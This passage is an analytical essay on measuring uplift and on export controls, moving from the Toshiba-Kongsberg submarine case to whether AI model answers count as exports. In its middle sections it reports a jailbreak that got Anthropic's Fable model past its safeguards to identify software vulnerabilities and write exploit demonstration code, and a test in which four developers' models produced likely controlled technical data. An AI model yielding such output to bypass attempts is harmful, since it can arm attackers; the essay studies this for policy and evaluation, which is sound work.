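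This claim is more modest than the one made in Congress, but it isn't trivial, because a country that can quickly convert a whole fleet is a bigger problem for its rivals than one that can make a few quiet submarines each year. An evaluator who asked only whether the Soviet Union could make a quiet propeller would have found no uplift and missed the increase in output.

The Soviet Union had other suppliers. In September 1987, Toshiba said that Soviet yards already had French equipment of this kind, as the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reported, though the company had an obvious interest in saying so. Norwegian police found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987, though most were less advanced.

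Counting these other sales makes the contribution of the 1983 and 1984 deliveries smaller and that of Western equipment as a whole larger. AI evaluators face much the same choice, between measuring what a new model adds and measuring how much AI models help in total, when they decide whether people in the comparison group may use last year's models.

### One billion dollars or a hundred

Officials and politicians also tried to estimate the cost of the damage, but the estimates differ by a factor of up to a hundred, which suggests that nobody knew. The Pentagon said that undoing the damage would cost at least $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Wicken reports estimates of up to $30 billion, and King's College London gives a range of $1 billion to $100 billion.

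The estimates also generally measured what the West would have to spend on new detection equipment rather than how much the Soviet Union benefited. Some of that spending would have happened anyway. The US Navy spent or budgeted $15 billion on research into new detection systems from 1983 to 1987, beginning before most of the machines were running. Attributing a share of such a programme to Toshiba and Kongsberg would require knowing how quiet Soviet submarines would have become without the companies' help.

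The people using the estimates also had their own purposes. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a personal account in a CIA journal, describes how Defense Department officials used and leaked the agency's information to argue for more spending on submarines and ways to detect them. State Department officials used it to press Japan and Norway for stronger export controls, and some members of Congress used it in a trade dispute with Japan. When the intelligence stopped helping the State Department's case, officials there who had wanted it began asking for procedures that would slow it down.

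The intelligence may still have been right. Japan and Norway both confirmed the illegal sales. But the evidence that the companies had shipped the machines was much stronger than the evidence about what the machines had done, and people debating the case in public often treated the two as equally certain.

### What a trial could have tested

A randomised trial can resolve some of these disputes. Suppose researchers gave 40 teams of engineers the records of an invented equipment failure and a mistaken explanation of it. Half the teams, chosen at random, would also receive an outside reviewer's comments. The researchers could then compare how many teams in each group found the true cause and how long they took.

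Such a trial would not need Franklin's guess about what the junior engineers were thinking. Some teams would notice the mistake on their own, and random assignment would spread them roughly evenly between the groups. The researchers could also give everyone the same reference books, so that the groups' materials differed only in the comments. Uplift trials handle prior ability and other sources of help this way, but officials judging the Chinese and Soviet cases could not. There was only one Chinese investigation of the 1996 crash, and it received the comments.

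Graders in Anthropic's exercise with expert teams estimated how much time was saved. Their approach was closer to the Defense Department's, because neither the graders nor the department had an unaided group for comparison.

A trial's result still depends on when the researchers stop. For example, a team working alone might have a 10 percent chance of finding a fault each month, and outside comments might raise this to 30 percent.

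| Trial ends after | Success alone | Success with comments | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 27% | 66% | 39 points |
| 12 months | 72% | 99% | 27 points |
| 24 months | 92% | Almost 100% | 8 points |

The comments are equally good in every row, and on average they shorten the search from 10 months to a little over 3. But a two-year trial would make them look unimportant, because almost everyone succeeds within that time. A capable government can usually keep trying, so the time saved may be a better measure of the help than the change in its chance of success. For a beginner who would never finish alone, a short trial may instead understate the help.

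A trial also can't easily show what a state or a well-funded group would do over several years. Volunteers in a trial use the help they are given, whereas China at first fixed the satellite cover in its own way, and the Soviet Union bought equipment from more than one supplier and also used spies. A government may have so many alternatives that one source of help hardly matters, or it may have engineers who can get far more out of a hint than any volunteer could. Researchers could narrow the gap by recruiting expert teams, but those teams would still lack the resources of a national rocket programme.

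The interagency team's greatest worry, that Chinese engineers would learn a better way to investigate failures, would be especially hard to test. The benefit might appear five years later in a different project, carried out by people who had never met the American reviewers, and a trial that followed only the original task would miss it. Researchers could look for some of this benefit by giving participants a new problem after taking the help away, but this would still measure what individuals had learned, not whether an organisation had changed how it worked.

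Repeated use raises a similar difficulty. In the Soviet case, the machines probably mattered because the shipyard could use them on one propeller after another. Most uplift trials test whether a participant completes a task once. Also counting how many times a participant completes it in a fixed period would capture some of this benefit. The trial would still not measure the cost to the other side, which depends on how quickly a rival navy notices the change and what it decides to build in response.

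## Whether an AI model's answers are exports

Lawyers disagree about whether an AI model's answer can be an export. When Loral faxed the reviewers' report to China in 1996, it sent an existing document to a known recipient. An AI model generates each answer on request, and the company running the model may know nothing about the user except an email address. The legal question became urgent in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

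### Rules that depend on content

In Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute argue that American export controls already cover some of what AI models write. The ITAR's definition of technical data and the EAR's definition of technology depend on what the information is for, not on whether a person or a machine produced it. If an engineer's unpublished instructions for making a radar part are controlled, the same instructions from a chatbot are too.

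This part of the argument is hard to fault, but it covers less than it may seem to. Most of a model's answers about radar would be general groundwork, which would fail the EAR's "required" test even if a weapons designer was asking.

If an answer is controlled, its exporter under the EAR is the person in the United States with authority "to determine and control" the sending of the item. The foreign user is the recipient, so Khawam and Schnabel think the most defensible choice is the company that runs the model and decides who can use it. They leave aside models that anyone can download. Civil liability under export law doesn't require intent, so the company could still be liable if a user tricked the model into answering. The definition fits the company awkwardly, though, because the company doesn't see an answer before its model sends it, whereas an engineer who emails a drawing has chosen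 what to send.

Khawam and Schnabel give several reasons why export controls can still be a problem even though much of what models produce is already public. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains, or work out something new. Some of its training data may count as public under the EAR but not under the ITAR, which accept only certain channels of publication, such as bookshops and libraries. A reply to one user also isn't a publication, even when anyone can use the model.

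The argument about combining facts is weakest when the model only collects and arranges them. BIS said in 2011 that public information stays outside the EAR when a paid service retrieves and organises it, and it isn't obvious why the rule should be different for a chatbot. The argument is much stronger if the model produces a manufacturing method that nobody has published. Whether the reply is private matters only in that case, because a published fact stays public when someone repeats it in an email.

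This question might not arise under the ITAR's rule on defense services, which covers assistance even when it uses only public information. The issue would then be whether a company is assisting a foreign person when its model answers a stranger.

The recipient's nationality and location also matter. In Khawam and Schnabel's example, information that could go to a Canadian in Canada without a licence might be a deemed export if given to a South African in the United States, and sending it to a Russian in Russia might be prohibited entirely. A chatbot usually can't tell these users apart, and users can lie about their nationality or location.

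Classifying an answer can also take an expert hours. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model gives 100 million answers a day and one in 100,000 is controlled. An automatic filter catches 99 percent of the controlled answers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. Each day it would flag 990 controlled answers and about 100,000 harmless ones, so the controlled share of the flagged answers would be

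990 ÷ (990 + 100,000) ≈ 1 percent.

Checking them at two hours each would take about 25,000 experts working eight-hour days, and ten controlled answers would still get through. The company could instead block whole subjects, but the control lists cover so much of aerospace, manufacturing and electronics that this would ruin the model for many legitimate users. Khawam and Schnabel recommend concentrating on the most sensitive subjects and accepting some failures elsewhere.

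### Four developers' models and one expert

The Law Reform Institute also tested whether models produce controlled information in practice. It asked publicly available models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of items on the Munitions List, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. It worked with an ITAR expert who had previously helped the State Department decide which items its rules cover. Every model produced information that would likely count as technical data in at least one category.

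Khawam and Schnabel describe the test as a proof of concept, and nobody built anything to check whether the answers were accurate. This weakens the legal finding as well as the practical one, because technical data is information required to design, make or use a military item, and instructions that don't work aren't required for any of those purposes. The legal finding also depends on correctly judging what was already public.

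The "at least one category" threshold is low, since a model could meet it by producing controlled information about one kind of item and nonsense about all the others. The institute has not named the categories, to avoid giving people a guide to getting around the rules, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The plain questions probably made the models look less capable than they were, since a determined user would have kept trying.

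The test had no baseline, which is the more serious limitation for an evaluator. It was designed to find out whether answers were controlled, not how much they would help anyone. It is therefore much stronger evidence that developers have a compliance problem than it is for any estimate of uplift.

### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026, the government acted against whole models without first settling how to classify their answers. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. As with the later 5.2 versions, Fable was for general use, while Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Amazon researchers then found a "jailbreak", a way past Fable's safeguards, that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit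 one.

On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, but not permanent residents. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

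Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Just Security called the is-informed letter's breadth unprecedented. A year earlier, the same administration had announced that it would drop a broader set of AI export rules because they would have stifled innovation.

The government relaxed the order in stages. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes a second letter, reported on June 26, that let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Access had depended on nationality under the first letter, but it now depended largely on employer, so a French engineer at a listed company could use Mythos while one elsewhere still needed a licence.

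On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, an automated filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

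### How much the jailbreak helped

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and found that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had given access only to routine defensive work, which Fable's safeguards blocked as a precaution.

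If these results are right, the reported answers gave little or no uplift to anyone who could use the other models. But the comparison covers only the answers Amazon's researchers obtained, so it's weaker evidence about what a more persistent user might have obtained with the same technique. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that's accurate, the order would be hard to justify by the jailbreak alone.

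The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said CAISI, not BIS, handled such assessments.

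The government's evidence is harder to weigh. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) complains that no one independently validated Amazon's findings and that there was no public written record.

Anthropic's defence depends on the baseline, because the same answers could show no uplift against one baseline and a good deal against another. Boeing's defence also depended on the baseline when it argued that an enemy had easier ways to get a sensor than buying a jet. A foreign availability review would count only sources outside the United States, so Kimi is the only rival model Anthropic named that would help its case. The comparison with rival models would carry no weight under California's SB 53, because the law's exclusion for public information requires a source other than a foundation model. OpenAI's 2021 baseline would also leave out every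 model on Anthropic's list.

Hoefer describes two tests a government could use to decide when to control a model. The first is whether the model materially adds to what an adversary can already do, which is close to measuring uplift. The second is whether the model has a sensitive capability, regardless of what else is available. This test is closer to how a control list works, and it's much easier to administer because officials don't have to keep track of every other model in the world, but it could cover nearly every leading model. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the second test too easily, since a government can't take a capability back once it has spread.

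After the episode, Anthropic began drafting a shared scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much human effort it takes to turn the result into an attack.
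- **Discoverability:** how easily someone could obtain the technique.

The scale accounts for how much work remains for the user, which the EAR's "required" test does not. Its weakness is that it measures capability gain against existing tools, including weaker AI models, so the baseline rises with each release. OpenAI uses a fixed 2021 baseline instead.

### Weights, answers or access

The legal argument is about what, if anything, crosses a border when a foreigner uses a model on an American server. The possible answers lead to very different controls.

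| If the export is | A control would cover | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Copies sent abroad and foreign employees who handle the weights | Ordinary users never receive them |
| The model's answers | Answers that contain controlled technology | Someone has to classify the answers and identify the recipients |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user, whatever they ask | Using remote software hasn't traditionally counted as an export |

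Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the weights the clearest fit, because they are the technology itself. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put some weights on the control list, but the Trump administration moved to rescind it that May. A control on weights would not have reached the users Commerce was worried about, since Anthropic keeps the weights on servers it controls. It would mainly have affected foreign employees, including some of the researchers who might have fixed the problem.

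Treating a model's answers as exports follows Khawam and Schnabel's reasoning. Rozenshtein thinks the EAR's definition of technology arguably covers answers that help someone develop or use controlled equipment or software for cyberattacks. But the June letter named the two models and did not identify any controlled answers, or any listed items that such answers would help someone make.

That leaves access, which is what the letter restricted. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access fits poorly under the deemed export rule, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user sees the model's replies but not its weights or source code. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

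The government's best response may be to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories do this. The Harvard essay compares it to working out a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs. Recovering source code this way is possible but difficult, and the EAR still exclude object code from the rule on deemed exports. Because distillation takes so many questions, a control aimed at it would make more sense if it depended on how many a user sent, but the June order applied equally to someone who asked only one.

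The letter's other legal grounds were odd too. One provision it cited concerns military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. This seems a more natural basis for controlling a new model, though it wouldn't establish that using one remotely is an export.

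The essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the EAR's exclusion for published software. I

t's a weak defence for Mythos, which only selected partners could use. For Fable, the public could use the service, but the software itself was secret.

OFAC's sanctions rules deal with remote services more directly than the EAR do, since they already prohibit some cloud services to Russia. But the sanctions statute exempts informational materials, so courts applying it would have to decide whether a model's answers qualify, perhaps using the distinction in *Amirnazmi* between standardised and bespoke material.

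### A lawsuit, a bill and a Chinese draft

A court could have settled some of this. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued the government in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that no statute authorised the order and that the exemption for informational materials protected the models. It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise policies of great importance.

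Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether access to a model is an export. Anthropic had chosen to negotiate instead of going to court.

At the July hearing, Kessler said he expected the government to develop more rules on the release of advanced models. For now, he pointed to a June 2 executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to show models to the government up to 30 days before release. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process, S&P Global reported. Developers cannot use this warning about enforcement to decide which answers are controlled.

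The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill that the U.S. House passed on January 12, 2026, would fill the gap in the law on remote use by letting the Commerce Department regulate "remote access" alongside exports. The term covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. A French researcher in Boston's use of a model on a server in Virginia would apparently count as remote access. The Secretary of Commerce would also have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

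The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page lists it as pending in the Senate, where it went to the banking committee. Rozenshtein takes the House's action as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover remote use, although one chamber's view doesn't prove it. The bill would strengthen the case for treating access as something the government can control, but it wouldn't settle when a particular reply contains controlled technology.

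China has proposed a different rule. Its draft of October 16, 2026 would control 23 AI technologies and cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology. It excludes access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company in Brazil that installed such a model on its own servers could therefore be receiving a controlled export, while a competitor that sent questions to the same model in China would not be, even if both got identical answers.

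This makes sense if China mainly wants to protect the technology inside its models, but it would do little to stop a foreign user from getting dangerous help. The American order in June instead restricted people who could ask the model questions but could not copy it directly.

The Chinese draft also uses a numerical threshold. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that it could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, or with certain world-leading capabilities. Like the petaflops in the American definition of a supercomputer, a parameter count measures the system itself and is fairly easy to check. But it's a rough guide to how much the model helps anyone, since a well-trained smaller model can outperform a larger one. The capabilities test may catch some of those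 smaller models, but someone will have to decide which capabilities count.

### Testing a model with foreign colleagues

If a model's answers can be exports, so can its answers to people testing it for danger. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that many leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals. Showing a controlled answer to a British colleague in San Francisco, for example, may be a deemed export. Prompts, testing protocols and reports can also contain controlled information, so a single evaluation may involve many exports.

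The two main sets of rules treat such exchanges differently. Under the EAR, some controlled biological technology needs no licence when it goes to members of the Australia Group, which include most of America's Western allies. This may be enough for many teams. The ITAR, which cover biological agents designed or modified for military purposes, require State Department approval for almost any foreign recipient. Their exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents.

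Approval can take a month or more. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its public release, so an application filed that day might still have been pending at launch. Evaluators can get authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people. But these authorisations have to specify the information, and an evaluation is partly meant to find out what information the model will produce.

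A developer may respond by using only American citizens and permanent residents as testers, which can make the results slower to obtain and less reliable. If the leading specialist on a laboratory method can't take part, the remaining testers may fail to get useful help from the model, or fail to recognise it when they do, and the model would then look safer than it is.

A company's private test results generally don't qualify for the EAR's exclusion for published information, so keeping results confidential doesn't exempt them from the regulations and can even be the reason they are covered.

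Some evaluators reduce the difficulty by asking a model to work on harmless organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones, because information about harmless organisms is much less likely to be controlled. Someone then has to judge how well success with the stand-in predicts success with the dangerous organism.

Companies face a related risk when their foreign employees use unreleased models, which may lack the usual safeguards. Khawam and Schnabel recommend technology control plans, which universities and arms manufacturers already use. Such a plan might include screening staff, restricting access and keeping records of what people ask the model. These measures work much better for known colleagues than they would for millions of anonymous users.

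In a submission to the White House on October 27, 2025, OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". It asked for general authorisations to test chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying for individual licences. The Energy Department's general authorisations under Part 810 already allow some nuclear assistance without an individual application.

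Bloomfield and colleagues propose something similar, with conditions. Approved organisations could work with specialists from low-risk countries if they screened their staff, kept evaluation records for the government and accepted periodic audits. They also want BIS and the State Department to explain how the current rules apply and to promise quicker decisions. The conditions for organisations seem reasonable, though a list of low-risk countries would still exclude some useful experts.

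They don't want to exempt AI models from export controls altogether, because the prospect of liability for a public model's answers gives developers a reason to test it. Civil liability can apply even to a company that didn't know what its model would reveal, so ignorance is little protection. But criminal liability depends on wilfulness, which could discourage testing. If a company releases a model after its own tests have produced controlled information, those tests could be used as evidence against it. A safe harbour that protected only the exchange of test results would not remove that risk.

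## How consistent and open export control judgments are

Exporters usually classify their own products against the Commerce and State Department lists, and often no official checks the classification. To use past decisions as reference answers, an evaluator would need to know who made them, whether others would have agreed, and whether the reasons are public.

### Who decides, and what they publish

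A company can ask BIS for an official classification of up to six items. It must supply technical specifications and either suggest a classification with reasons or explain what makes the item ambiguous. BIS then names the matching entry on the Commerce Control List or confirms that none applies. BIS's *§ 750.2 Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* sets a deadline of 14 days for classifications and 30 days for advisory opinions, which can interpret any part of the EAR.

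Neither answer settles whether the item falls under the Commerce Department's jurisdiction, as BIS (2010) made explicit in an amendment to its rules. The company needs a commodity jurisdiction determination from the State Department to settle that. eCFR's *§ 120.12 Commodity jurisdiction determination requests* directs the department to consult Defense and Commerce and to consider the item's form, fit, function, performance, and history of design and use. An applicant who disagrees can appeal twice, both times to more senior State Department officials.

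The State Department publishes far more export control judgments than BIS does. Vaquill, a company that sells access to legal data, counts 5,903 jurisdiction determinations on the State Department's public list since 2010. BIS's *Advisory Opinions* has about 40 selected opinions from 2003 to 2023, some with identifying details removed. BIS's *Publicly available classification information* invites companies to provide links to their own classifications, which BIS does not check.

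The State Department's list is much longer, but the rule on these determinations does not require the department to publish its reasons. Without them, an evaluator can see how a product was classified, but not which feature decided the classification.

Export control judgments also change over time. In August 2025 the State Department took certain anti-jamming systems for satellite navigation off the US Munitions List, partly because the old wording could hold back civil navigation, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC to Finalize USML Changes, Create Underwater Drone License Exemption* (2025). The change did not make the systems less useful to an army, so someone comparing decisions from different years could mistake a change of policy for a difference in danger.

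### Thirty-five percent disagreement

The most detailed public figures on disagreement between departments are more than twenty years old. They come from *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. It covers 802 jurisdiction determinations that the State Department made between October 1997 and May 2001. When Commerce and Defense both gave advice, they contradicted each other 35 percent of the time.

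Agreement in 65 percent of cases is less impressive than it sounds, because two departments choosing between two answers will often agree by luck. Suppose each recommended Commerce control in 36 percent of cases, which is how often the State Department finally decided that way. Two departments choosing at random at that rate would agree 0.36² + 0.64², or about 54 percent, of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between graders, is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it would be

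(0.65 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.24,

which would be poor for two people marking the same exam. But companies ask for these determinations when they are unsure, so the sample consists largely of hard cases. The departments presumably agreed far more often about ordinary goods.

GAO also examined 12,457 classification requests that Commerce completed in fiscal years 1998 to 2001. Commerce had referred only 40 to State and Defense. The three departments agreed that 12 of the 40 involved items under State's control and 9 involved items under Commerce's. Another 18 needed a full jurisdiction review, and the company withdrew the remaining one.

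GAO found 253 more requests that seemed to meet Commerce's own criteria for referral. Commerce disputed this and denied that it had misclassified anything. In 212 of the 253 cases, Commerce had given no classification and had told the company either that State controlled the item or that State should review it, so the figure is not a count of wrong answers. But Commerce failed to tell State about those 212 cases, which matters because makers of military items have to register with State even if they never export.

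GAO found several cases in which Commerce had classified items that belonged under State's control. In one, two competitors sold the same explosive detection devices. The first could export them to most countries without a licence because of a Commerce classification, while the second applied to State for a licence each time. This continued until the second company complained and State ruled that it controlled the devices. A collection of decisions from before the complaint would have included two contradictory answers for the same product.

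The State Department put 33 requests about space equipment, most of them from 1999, on hold without an answer while the departments argued over what a change in the law had transferred. Meanwhile, some companies exported such equipment through State and another exported it through Commerce.

Later reviews give a mixed picture. The Offices of Inspector General (2007) of six agencies jointly reviewed exports to China and reported adequate coordination during disputes over licence applications for civilian items, but said the Defense Department needed to document its analyses better. Two of the review's three volumes are not public. A follow-up, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Interagency Review of Prior Inspector General Recommendations Related to U.S. Export Controls* (2008), counted 234 of 273 earlier recommendations as closed, although agencies had not carried out all 234.

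Disagreement could also occur within a single agency, as when BIS officials differed over whether "use" meant all six activities or any one.

These reviews predate the 2013 definition of "specially designed", so they are a poor guide to how often officials disagree today. Under the current rules, a company can ask the government to confirm that a part is not specially designed because it differs only trivially from a part used in an uncontrolled product. Commerce, State and Defense must all agree, so one objection is enough for a refusal. If each department were independently 80 percent likely to agree, the request would succeed 0.8³, or about 51 percent, of the time. An evaluator who saw only a refusal couldn't tell whether all three departments had objected or just one.

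### The riflescope decision

In 2007 Doli Pulungan tried to send 100 Leupold riflescopes to Indonesia through Saudi Arabia. He thought an American embargo on Indonesia was still in force, although it had ended two years earlier. The Munitions List covered riflescopes "manufactured to military specifications", and prosecutors charged him with attempting to export the scopes without a licence.

At Pulungan's trial, a State Department official testified that this model of scope met the description, but would not say what the specifications were or why the department thought the scope met them. Prosecutors did not produce the department's decision. The judge told the jury to accept the classification as a matter of law, and it convicted him. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin (2008) upheld the verdict, and Pulungan received four years in prison.

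The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed Pulungan's conviction. Chief Judge Easterbrook (2009), in *United States of America v. Doli Syarief Pulungan*, objected to a decision kept "in a desk drawer, taken out only for use at a criminal trial". Congress had barred courts from reviewing designations of defense articles made in regulations, but no regulation named this riflescope. The government therefore had to prove that the scope fitted the regulations' description of a defense article.

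Although the objection to secrecy is the best-known part of the opinion, the court reversed because prosecutors had not shown that Pulungan knew the scope was a defense article. The court was willing to assume that it was one. The State Department had told the manufacturer so in 2003, but Pulungan was not an industry insider. His printout of a retailer's page saying that it could not export the scope proved little, since Amazon had a similar notice on its page for a chocolate bar.

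Pulungan never disputed that the scope was made to military specifications, so the case is not evidence that the State Department misclassified it. But nobody outside the department could check the classification.

Easterbrook accepted that some details might be legitimately secret and pointed to a law that lets courts examine classified evidence without publishing it. Similarly, AI developers that withhold test results as too dangerous to release can show them to an outside reviewer in confidence.

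### Phase shifters and converters

The second case depended on timing. Zhen Zhou Wu and Yufeng Wei ran Chitron, a company that bought electronic parts in the United States and sold them in China. In June 2006 it exported two models of phase shifter, a small chip that adjusts the timing of one wave relative to another. The chips apparently had some use in civil aviation and mobile phones.

The departments had already disagreed about these chips. Commerce classified them as civilian items with military uses in February 2002. In August 2003, a Defense Department committee told the manufacturer that State should control them, but the committee gave this advice orally and never published it. State ruled that one model was on the Munitions List in December 2007, 18 months after the exports. For the other model, State provided only a certificate, which it sent to the court before the trial, years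 after the exports.

In *United States of America v. Zhen Zhou Wu*, the trial judge told the jury not to question the State Department's conclusions. The First Circuit, which had also decided *Lachman*, held that this was wrong. Chief Judge Lynch (2013) reasoned that officials cannot take the question away from the jury by deciding after the fact that someone's conduct broke the law. The court threw out each defendant's two Munitions List convictions but upheld the rest, which left Wu with 15 of his 17 convictions.

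Wu and Wei also argued that the Munitions List entry was too vague. It covered parts specifically designed for certain military electronics, except those "in normal commercial use". The court rejected this argument and said that a rule can be clear enough even if officials disagree about a particular case. Two police officers, for instance, might disagree about whether a shotgun barrel is longer than 18 inches.

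That comparison overstates how consistently officers can apply the entry. They can agree on how to use a tape measure, but they have no similar method for deciding how much commercial use is normal.

Another part of the case did involve a measurable standard. Chitron had exported converters that turn digital signals into analog ones or the reverse, and the Commerce Control List covered converters rated to work from −55 to 125 degrees Celsius. The trial judge had given the jury a similar faulty instruction about the converters, but the appeal court found the error harmless because nobody disputed the manufacturers' temperature ratings. For one of the converters, the court simply compared the manufacturer's ordering information with the regulation.

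In a single case, the judges could check the result of a numerical test, while the government had been divided for years over a descriptive one. Even so, the temperature range is only a rough sign of military value.

### Why courts usually accept the agencies' answers

*Pulungan* and *Wu* are exceptions, because a statute bars courts from reviewing designations and so keeps most arguments about what belongs on the Munitions List out of court. In 1996 a federal trial court held in *Karn v. Department of State* that the bar also covered individual jurisdiction determinations. The Seventh Circuit took the opposite view in *Pulungan*, and the First Circuit left the question open in *Wu*. In two earlier cases, appeal courts had allowed official designations to bind juries, but officials had made those designations before the defendants acted.

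Congress has also given the agencies wide discretion over civilian items. Cremean (2025) writes in *AI Export Controls* that policymakers drafted the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 broadly so that agencies could interpret it expansively.

Courts also expect more of exporters than of the general public. In *Wu*, the First Circuit noted that businesses can be expected to consult the rules, that they can ask the State Department in advance, and that only wilful violations are crimes. But asking in advance can be slow and difficult. In GAO's audit, 62 percent of jurisdiction determinations took longer than the 95-day limit, and two companies said the delays had made them reluctant to ask again. To ask about an item it didn't make, a company also normally needs a letter from the manufacturer, although the State Department may accept an explanation of why there isn't one.

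Because courts defer to the agency, a ruling for the government often means only that the agency had the power to decide. An evaluator shouldn't count the ruling as a second, independent expert opinion that the item was dangerous.

### A language model tries classification

AI may soon do some of this work. In 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of example questions. The model could look up the regulations but had no other special tools. IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* calls the results promising and recommends that BIS run a pilot.

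In one question, the model recognised an Nvidia AI accelerator board from a picture alone. In another, it worked out from a product's name that it was a controlled machine for making advanced chips, made by the Dutch company ASML, even though the researcher had mistyped the name. It also converted units accurately and combined a list entry with a definition from elsewhere in the regulations.

IAPS presents these as qualitative findings and gives no accuracy rate, so they show that the model can do such tasks but not how often it fails. The questions also made the tasks easier. In one answer, the model noticed that the figures in the description matched the thresholds in a particular entry. A question that describes a converter by its range of −55 to 125 degrees gives the model the relevant figure, whereas a real request might include it only in a long data sheet. IAPS wants future tests to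 use realistic documents and to cover more products and several developers' models.

IAPS says no errors are acceptable. It also argues that checking a classification takes as much work as making one, so a model is useful only if it is at least as reliable as a licensing officer. The claim about checking seems too strong, since someone given the right entry and the relevant line of a data sheet may need only a minute to confirm them, though an incorrect answer of "no entry applies" would take much longer to catch.

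Finding reference answers is the harder problem. IAPS sensibly recommends testing unusual and ambiguous items, because officials already know how to classify the common ones. But officials are also most likely to disagree about ambiguous items. If the phase shifters had been in such a test in 2004, a model's answer of "Commerce" would have matched the only formal classification and contradicted the Defense Department. A benchmark could record the disagreement instead of choosing one department's answer, but BIS would have to release that information or run the test itself.

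### The decisions that outsiders can see

Wu's case, like those of Ho and Roth, shows why prosecutions are a badly skewed sample. The evidence included his advice that staff avoid submitting information about customers, and his remark to a worried manager, "I'm not afraid to go to jail. Are you?" Someone who studied only convictions would learn a lot about concealment but little about which parts matter most to a weapon. A model trained to predict convictions from court records might do well by looking for lies and ignoring the technology.

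Settlements are even less informative. When BIS (2009) settled with the company Thralow, it ordered publication of the proposed charging letter, the settlement agreement and a three-page order. Documents like these can show what the government alleged and what the company agreed to pay, but not how well the allegations would have stood up to a defence. A company may settle even a weak case against it because fighting would cost more.

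Licensing files would be a better sample because they include ordinary transactions by honest exporters. The Export Control Reform Act protects identifying information in these files, so the public mostly sees totals. The government did not publish its June 2026 letter to Anthropic either.

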